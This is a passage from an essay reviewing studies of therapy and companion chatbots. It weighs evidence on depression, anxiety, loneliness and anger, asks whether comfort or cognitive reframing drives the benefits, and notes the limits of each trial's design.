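The effects on depression were large, at about 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations, and lasted through the month after the main treatment period. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their alliance with it about as highly as people rate theirs with human therapists.

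Therabot's users got both a warm listener and techniques from established therapies, so the trial can't show which helped. Supportive therapy, which doesn't use those techniques, beats control groups by more than half a standard deviation. We can't subtract one effect from the other because the populations and control groups differ, but being heard could account for a good part of Therabot's effect. The breakup trial of *overit* has the same weakness, since its control group had nobody to talk to.

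A trial of another chatbot, Kai, included a tougher comparison, face-to-face group therapy. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, researchers assigned 995 distressed university students to Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai's users improved modestly more than both other groups on anxiety, life satisfaction and well-being, and these differences remained three months later. Their depression improved more than that of students on the waiting list, but not more than that of students in group therapy. The students reported their own symptoms, and group therapy differs from a private chatbot in too many ways for this result to isolate the effect of comfort or reframing.

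Rollwage and colleagues compared the therapeutic competence of a directed system with that of plain language models. However, if the meta-analyses of supportive therapy are right, a large advantage in technique can come with only a small difference in how people feel at the end.

### Loneliness after a day and after a month

Comfort might be expected to help most with loneliness, and it does help in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. Feeling heard explained much of the effect.

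*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a longer experiment with less encouraging results. Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In every condition, the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people.

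The researchers assigned the topics but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than heavier use making them lonelier. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group that went four weeks without it. The two studies are compatible, because a chatbot can relieve loneliness on the day without reducing it over a month. Nils and Rimé's participants also felt less lonely straight after talking to a warm companion, but the effect was gone two days later.

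Neither study tested a chatbot that used the later stages. It is reasonable to hope that asking Ruth who would be least surprised by her kindness, or what kept her from ringing her niece, might do more for her loneliness than another pleasant evening's chat, but no trial has tested this.

### Comfort as an opening

*Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, is the closest match to a trial of comfort against reframing. It tested whether emotional validation improves reappraisal by a chatbot. According to UCLA Anderson Review, participants wrote at least 80 words about something at work that had made them angry, rated their annoyance, and then discussed the incident with a chatbot, which some believed was a human expert. Anger fell in every group, most in conversations that began with validation.

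This result supports the order most therapists use. Validation seems to make reframing work better, perhaps because people listen more readily to someone who has understood them. The result doesn't show how well validation would work alone, or whether the anger returned the next morning. A full test would copy Nils and Rimé's four groups with chatbots, let people talk about their own troubles, and follow them for at least a month.

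How the reframing happens also seems to matter. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a technology company answered 11 questions about a stressful situation. The chatbot acknowledged and clarified their answers but left them to reinterpret the situation themselves. Their stress about the situation fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so some of that drop could have come from simply spending time on the problem.

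In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants, nearly all graduate students, to write about a stressful experience and then read a more constructive version written by GPT-4o. Most felt less negative emotion afterwards, but they also felt that the new version was less authentic and less their own. Some experienced it as a validating mirror, and others as a second self that could motivate or alienate them. A reframing can evidently make people feel better without persuading them that it is true of their own lives, and a mood rating taken soon afterwards would not show whether they believed it.

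### What users want from the conversation

Many users value the comfort itself. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, participants often said they felt validated and liked having somewhere to reflect without being judged, even though the chatbot was meant mainly to make them reconsider. Others were uneasy about empathy from a machine. Users in the breakup trial were similarly divided over being challenged.

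Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Many described an "emotional sanctuary", and some reported better relationships or healing after trauma and loss, changes that last well beyond a soothing chat. The sample was small and made up of people who wanted to share their experiences, so the study can't show how common such changes are. Participants also wanted chatbots to have better memory and to be able to lead the therapeutic process, which they mostly had to do themselves.
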